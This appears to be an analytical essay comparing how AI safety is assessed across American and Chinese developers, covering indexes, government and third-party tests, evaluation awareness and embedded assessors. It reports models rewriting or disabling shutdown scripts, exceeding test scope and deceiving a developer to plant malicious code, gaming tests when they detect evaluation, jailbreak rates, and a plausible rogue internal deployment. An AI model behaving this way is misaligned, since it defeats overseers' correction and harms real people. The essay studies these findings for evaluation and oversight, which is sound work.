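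In the current harms domain, part of the evidence comes from benchmarks that other organisations run on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba earned a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek got a D-, the same as Meta. The Chinese companies did much better where graders could use evidence of a model's behaviour than where they had to rely on its documentation. This suggests that an F for risk assessment is a poor summary of a Chinese model's safety as a whole. It doesn't prove that the companies had done unpublished work on severe risks, since the benchmarks mostly cover more ordinary safety problems.

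The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it can't verify most of the claims in them. Some important practices are missing from the index. For instance, the institute did not try to grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish it.

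The index took several steps to reduce these problems. Its grading sheets explained China's rules to experts who might not know them, so that the experts would not judge Chinese companies only by American disclosure habits. Its survey let companies describe unpublished practices, including how they monitor the internal deployment of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, in xAI's case for the first time since the index began.

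The survey was therefore least helpful for the companies the public knew least about. Answering it was also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. That is reasonable in a measure of openness, but a company that ignored the survey gave up both credit for replying and a chance to correct the record in other domains.

Averaging can also hide disagreement among the experts. If all seven graded a domain, three Bs and four Fs would average to a D+, as would seven D+ grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed. The experts also did not share a fixed set of weights, so one could care most about dangerous capability evaluations and another about independent review.

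The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This indicator measures a company's policy position more than its safety work, since a company could do careful safety testing and still oppose such a ban. Its effect on the overall grade is probably small because it is only one of 37.

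Several judgements in the index are out of date. For example, the institute criticised DeepSeek for having no published safety framework and recommended that it write one. DeepSeek published its policy on systemic risks five months later, as Ma also notes in the Global Times. The F for frameworks was fair in July, but a December comparison that includes it should also mention the new policy.

OpenAI has acted on some of the institute's advice as well. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely, and OpenAI partly did this with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests first. The institute also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, but the leaders still had the final decision on Astra.

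### Scores for openness and for written policies

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only companies' openness, a narrower subject than that of the Future of Life Institute's index. In the December 2025 edition, researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering subjects such as training data, computing power, the model itself and how people use it. A company earns a point for disclosing enough about an indicator, even if the facts reflect badly on it. A developer that reported doing no biology tests could in principle be more transparent than one that ran ten and described none.

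The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM came first with 95, though it does not make the most capable models. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. DeepSeek scored 32, just above Meta's 31, and Alibaba scored 26, well above xAI's 14.

The gap between the countries is much smaller on Stanford's index than in the risk assessment grades. DeepSeek and OpenAI were only three points apart on the index, probably because Stanford gives credit for the engineering details that Chinese technical reports cover well. Both measures can be accurate, because a company can be open about how it built a model without saying which dangers it looked for.

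Stanford's graders can be exacting about those details. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* assesses DeepSeek's account of where it got its training data. DeepSeek had disclosed that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not deliberately added such material in the final stage of the main training run. The graders accepted that DeepSeek had clarified how it acquired the data for V3, but objected that it had not distinguished material it collected from the web from material in existing public datasets, such as e-books.

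The nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company does well on the analysis criteria, for example, if it turns a general wish to avoid disaster into a measurable limit and commits to a response if a model reaches it.

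Scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in them. Almost none of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept or specified the point at which they would pause development. Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold concerns the same weakness in a system card.

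None of the twelve companies was Chinese, because no Chinese company had published a comparable framework at the time. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a detailed one with Concordia AI, but it is a research institute and does not compete with DeepSeek or Alibaba in the way another company would. Chinese companies therefore have no scores in that assessment, which is different from scoring zero. Graders can now assess DeepSeek's policy. It would probably lose marks on the analysis criteria because it relies on expert judgement where SaferAI looks for numerical limits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have lost marks for similar reasons.

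SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's framework grades should not count as two independent findings. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had gathered, although the institute's own experts decided the grades. If SaferAI misread a company's framework, the mistake could affect both results. Agreement between them mainly indicates that two sets of graders reached similar opinions about the same documents.

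### Do these studies reward good writing?

One objection to all these studies is that they reward companies for writing about safety more than for practising it. For example, graders had no DeepSeek framework to assess until 3 December 2026, when the company published a 12-page policy. DeepSeek would then have deserved a higher grade for its framework even if nobody in its laboratories had changed anything.

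Companies also have commercial reasons to write well about safety. A long system card can reassure customers, regulators and the investors Sarah Sun had in mind, so a grade based on it may partly measure how much a company gains from publishing. Chinese companies that gain less from publishing would get lower grades for the same safety work.

Companies know the scoring criteria in advance, so they can write their documents to meet them. SaferAI estimates that a company could score 52% by adopting existing practices, which is encouraging, but a company could get much of that score by copying the relevant promises into its own framework. Its score would then rise before anyone knew whether employees had followed the framework.

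The Future of Life Institute shares some of this concern. Its experts found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It responds partly by collecting other evidence, such as benchmark results, news investigations and records of how companies dealt with serious incidents. Despite Anthropic's good documentation and its top grade, the experts also criticised the company for its military work.

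The grades provide some support for the institute. No company did better in risk assessment than in information sharing, and Anthropic got a C+ in the first and a B+ in the second. If the experts had only rewarded openness, the grades should have been closer together. They apparently read detailed accounts of safety testing and still found much of the testing inadequate. This is reassuring about the grades of companies that publish a lot, but not about those of a company such as DeepSeek, because the experts could not grade tests it did not disclose.

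People disagree about how much credit to give such a company. The essay *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities without disclosing it. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five, and adds that the lack of transparency would be a problem even if it did. The estimate is the author's personal judgement, but the second point is a strong reply to the marketing objection. Private testing may make a model safer, but customers and foreign governments cannot rely on tests they know nothing about, and other researchers cannot find mistakes in them.

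Publishing also exposes a company to checks it could otherwise avoid, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that tries to improve its score by copying an impressive promise could later be fined for not keeping it. The marketing objection is therefore weaker for companies under that law than for companies with purely voluntary policies.

High grades are good evidence that a company has made itself easier to hold to account, but weaker evidence that its models are safe. Low grades based on missing documents are even weaker evidence that a company's models are dangerous. A researcher comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek could reasonably conclude from these studies that Anthropic has disclosed far more about its work on severe risks, but would need to test the models to conclude that Claude is safer than DeepSeek's models by a similar margin.

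## Independent tests of the models the papers describe

A third-party evaluation can confirm what a company wrote about its model, contradict it, or add a result the company never published. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, did all three in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared Z.ai's claims about the Chinese model with CAISI's own results.

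Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. Z.ai also claimed that the model's ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this after running PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

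CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards and the hijacking of AI agents, areas where Z.ai had published no benchmark results. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model, and it refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. A developer that published only refusal tests with openly malicious requests could have missed this weakness.

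Outside testers can make mistakes too. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for such questions, so a tester who overlooked the prompt could have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks to check that it was running the model correctly. When an outside result contradicts a release paper, a check like this gives readers more reason to trust the outside result.

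### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek's April 2026 papers on V4 contained no safety test results. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reported many such results for the version DeepSeek released on 13 August.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed in advance to pay Concordia a fee that did not depend on the findings. Concordia alone did the work, from designing the tests to drawing the conclusions. DeepSeek had no say over the findings and did not review them. METR had less independence when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

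DeepSeek still chose its evaluator, and an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The assessment also came out more than three months after the release, too late to influence it.

Concordia tested five areas of risk and compared the model with its April predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
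| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is weaker than the best models tested |
| Manipulation | Worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor; avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often, but still less than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long |

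In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best proprietary and open-weight models. If that is right, the model would fall into L1, the lowest tier of DeepSeek's December policy. But Concordia warns that a less capable model can still be risky to deploy, and Concordia's results on safeguards support the warning.

Concordia ran the model with and without guardrails, the extra protections a provider can add. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia's jailbreaks, which adapted to the model's answers, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

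A paper about a model does not cover every way people will use it. Some customers use V4 Pro through a service with guardrails, while others download the weights and run them with no outside protection. A reported 12% rate of resisting shutdown could be accurate for the first group and far too low for the second. American papers have the same problem. OpenAI tested jailbreaks on Astra without its product filters, and Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos. Before using any safety score, a reader needs to know which version the tester ran and which protections were on.

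Concordia's assessment has limits. It tested the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to it, so the results do not show what someone could do by retraining the downloaded weights. The model also sometimes looked for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Concordia found few exact shortcuts but thought the tendency deserved continued attention.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI of Beijing, tested a different DeepSeek model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October through DeepSeek's public API, without funding, free computing or special access from the company. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

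Fangcun's 39% is close to Concordia's 40%, but the models and tests were different, so the match may be a coincidence. The paid evaluator's result was still about as embarrassing as the unpaid one's, which is some evidence that DeepSeek's money did not soften the assessment. Fangcun's result also suggests that a clear instruction can matter as much as a filter. If a company reported only the 2%, the figure would be accurate, but for a setup that many users would never create.

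### US government tests of Chinese models

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. It summarised a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow hidden malicious instructions.

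These results look very different from DeepSeek's own evaluation in *Nature* that month, which rated R1 as moderately safe, but the two do not directly contradict each other. DeepSeek compared R1 with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while CAISI compared a later version of R1 with newer American models such as GPT-5. R1 could have been about as safe as the older American model and much less safe than the newer ones. A customer choosing a model in late 2025 would have found CAISI's comparison more useful.

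CAISI's next report, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, focused on ability and censorship. CAISI found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A release paper that reports results in only one language may therefore miss large differences between languages.

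CAISI tested the April version of V4 Pro soon after its release. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap was small on some familiar tests and much larger on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
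|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges, but still gave readers a measure of dangerous ability that DeepSeek's technical report lacked.

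To combine the tests, CAISI used a statistical method developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates the chance that the model will solve the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so V4 Pro should solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving. Each score had a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way, too small to explain the 199-point gap.

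CAISI's choice of tests could still have affected the result. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which prevented it from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well. But it chose to weight five fields equally, including hacking and abstract reasoning, whereas DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning. Someone who cares only about mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three tests, could reasonably prefer DeepSeek's estimate, but CAISI's evaluation is better evidence of the model's overall level.

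In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

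The network had no active defenders, so this does not mean K3 could break into a well-protected company. The testers also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore shows which models were best at hacking, but not which would help a criminal most, because a weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

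### How much the tester's interests matter

The US government wants American AI companies to win customers from Chinese ones. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, presented the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison with "adversary AI" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

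Political leaders can also affect which results the public sees. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI may therefore have run tests that it has not made public, and a company may have run tests that its paper does not report.

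National interest probably affects the choice of questions more than the scores. CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, but its published findings include no similar test of American official narratives. An American agency can legitimately test for Chinese narratives, but that test can make only one country's models look bad.

The scores are harder to slant because anyone with enough computing power can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

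CAISI's comparisons of safeguards need more careful interpretation. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, it tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, and the Chinese models as someone would run them after downloading the weights. This comparison is fair for a company planning to run a Chinese model on its own computers, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's API could give different results.

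Readers can be more confident when testers with different interests reach similar conclusions. Several groups tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. In September, CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. They bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their own simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

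AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, which also tested Astra. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

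Together, these results are strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. The evidence that its safeguards are much worse than Claude's is weaker, because it comes from the company that makes Claude. The Chinese testers Concordia and Fangcun have also criticised Chinese models, so a tester's nationality alone is a poor reason to dismiss a result.

The British institute has its own government's interests, but Britain has less at stake in the commercial contest between American and Chinese developers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports its finding that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with proprietary ones in hacking during 2026. This is consistent with CAISI's results for individual models, since GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3 each did better than the open models before them. (The American centre has since changed its name, and NIST now lists its work under CAISSI.)

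### Retests of American models

Outside tests have supported some of the most alarming claims American companies make about their own models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and limited access to it for that reason. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. When CAISI later tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks from known software flaws, it scored 57.2%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

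In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access on and Anthropic's outer hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving the developer.

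Anthropic published the model's system card in June, so the card could not have described this incident. It accurately recorded what Anthropic had chosen to report by then, but a reader who relied on it in August would have missed one of the most important facts about the model. Anthropic published its own investigation alongside the institute's in October. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review shows that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on testing by the British institute and METR, so outside tests can also improve the next release paper.

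Within days of Claude Fable 5.2's release in November, an outside researcher tested how the model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being evaluated, a question Anthropic's card had left largely unanswered. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the researcher added one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

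Anthropic had found a related effect in the same underlying model. The Mythos 5.2 card reports strong signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and counted only cases where awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

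The outside test suggests that knowing it was being tested made Fable 5.2 behave much better, at least in that environment. The researcher calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used an environment built as a trap, and the researcher tried only one change to the prompt, chosen because it had been the most informative in earlier work. Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from letting it work that out. Even so, the experiment is simple enough for Anthropic to repeat on a larger scale and publish the results in its next card.

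Outsiders may not have time for such checks before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far less time with new models than they used to. Outsiders can test without that deadline after a release, but by then people are already using the model.

### When models recognise a test

Chinese models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published results from a version of an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional situations where someone threatens their goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

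The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the scores:

| Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |

The Next Web describes these scores as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its response. Chow describes them only as the share in which it recognised the test, which is a weaker claim and the safer reading. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, but a low score also makes the model's other results easier to trust.

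The figures are higher for newer models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says, citing *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by Britain's AISI, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. This does not contradict the 43% in Anthropic's card, which came from different tests and a different measure. AISI counted runs in which the model considered the possibility, even if it then dismissed it or behaved no differently, whereas Anthropic counted cases in which awareness appeared to affect a choice.

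Awareness can badly distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of runs when they suspect nothing and in 2% when they suspect a test. If a model is suspicious in a share *a* of the test runs, the tester will measure:

misbehaviour rate = *a* × 2% + (1 − *a*) × 20%

In an invented example, a model that suspects it is being tested in 17% of runs gets an unsafe-behavior rate of about 17%, while one that suspects this in 80% of runs gets 5.6%. The second model looks three times as safe, even though the two behave identically when they suspect nothing. A lower rate for a Claude model than for a DeepSeek model therefore may not mean that Claude behaves better in normal use.

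The suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations for the British institute. They found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. A model that believes nobody real can get hurt may do things in a test that it would not do elsewhere, so the test may exaggerate the danger.

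But this explanation does not fully excuse Mythos 5, because it often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. This advice is sound, because the model had been wrong in July about who was real.

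Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Concordia and Fangcun had the same difficulty interpreting results from DeepSeek's models. In Concordia's shutdown test, the models often showed awareness of being tested, so the true rate of resistance without guardrails could be higher or lower than 40%.

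A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it can recognise outside evaluators' tests as easily as the developer's. Running each test with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did, gives at least a rough idea of the effect. Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because awareness lowers a model's score only if the model tries to do badly. Records of a model's ordinary work are better evidence of its behaviour than any staged scenario, but the companies hold most of those records.

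## Evidence from inside the companies

Much of a company's safety work cannot be observed by testing the model it releases. An outside tester can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but needs access to staff and records to learn what permissions the company gives its own AI agents, how many people supervise them and why managers approved the release. A few American companies have begun to give selected outsiders this access.

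### What testing a model cannot reach

Internal deployment is the largest gap in the evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. If a model used this way misbehaves, it can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. A tester who buys access to Claude can look for the misbehaviour, but cannot see which systems the internal agents can reach or whether anyone checks their logs.

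Companies disclose almost as little about safety staffing. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in each of their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas, but only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. The question did not cover how much computing power each company devotes to safety research.

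The security of model weights is even harder to check. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could run it without the filters that its system card describes. To test a company's defences, outsiders would need permission to try to break in, and a detailed public account of the defences could help a thief.

Companies also control which outside results they publish. OpenAI told the institute that it has the final say on the contents of its system cards, and that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also said that some testers, including government ones, prefer to keep their full findings private. Google DeepMind has the final say on its model cards too. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a card includes every outside evaluation, though this does not prove that either company has hidden a bad result.

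Release decisions are hard to reconstruct even when a company publishes its rules. Google has a safety framework and regularly publishes model cards, but the institute could not establish which body at Google can stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

### What companies said about internal deployment

The institute's survey had three questions on internal deployment. The first asked whether outside safety tests had finished before or after broad internal deployment, which it defined as normal use by many teams. OpenAI answered "after" for GPT-5.5, meaning its staff were already using the model widely when the tests finished. The model's card reports tests by several outside groups, and a reader could easily assume that they came before anyone relied on the model.

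OpenAI also told the institute that internal deployment itself becomes a risk once a model is very good at hacking, because the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It described an automated monitor that reads the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents, including their chains of thought, and flags actions that may break security rules or go against the user's intent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were doing hacking exercises, not ordinary coding. An accurate description of everyday monitoring can therefore leave out the riskiest internal use.

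| Company | When outside tests finished | Safeguards reported for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After broad internal use | Automated monitoring of coding agents |
| Meta | Before broad internal use | No answer |
| Z.ai | It commissioned no outside tests | Apparently filters against misuse, logs kept for at least 30 days and live monitoring |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer |
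| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |

In its summary, the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, but its record of the answers also includes Meta's timing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind returned the survey but left all three questions blank. Both companies had recently let METR study their internal use of AI, so the blanks are poor evidence that they had no safeguards.

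In one survey answer, Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final round of safety tests and the release, and that the model card had not mentioned them. The changes may have had almost no effect on the results, but readers of the card had no way of knowing that the scores were for a slightly different model than the one released.

In its answers, OpenAI mentions a mistake it had reported in May 2026, when it said it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some released models. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the mistake by testing the models, because it was in the training process.

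### Evaluators who work inside the company

METR first tried a broad inspection of this kind in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' defences.

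That finding had no natural place in a release paper because it was about how companies used their models internally, not about any one product. METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant to its main conclusions.

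In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

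OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ from Anthropic's:

| | METR's pilot at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Top internal models, raw chains of thought and private information | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
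| Redaction | Each company decided which of its private information METR could publish | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Veto or delay | No veto over the report, but companies could withdraw silently | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Delaying an assessor's findings can matter as much as redacting them. If an assessor finds a problem a week before a launch and publishes a month after it, even a complete finding may arrive too late for customers deciding whether to adopt the model. Anthropic's terms address redactions by letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

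METR has also published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and a study that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring by attacking it. Such investigations can check OpenAI's own account of the incident, which the Astra card uses to explain its new controls.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as system cards. A risk report covers the company's models and practices over several months, including internal use. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to nonpublic material.

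In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

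The next report, published in August, shows how much more certain a public version can sound than the private one. In the public version, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

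In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. That judgment depended on how Anthropic's researchers were using Claude, so nobody could have reached it by testing the model from outside.

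METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

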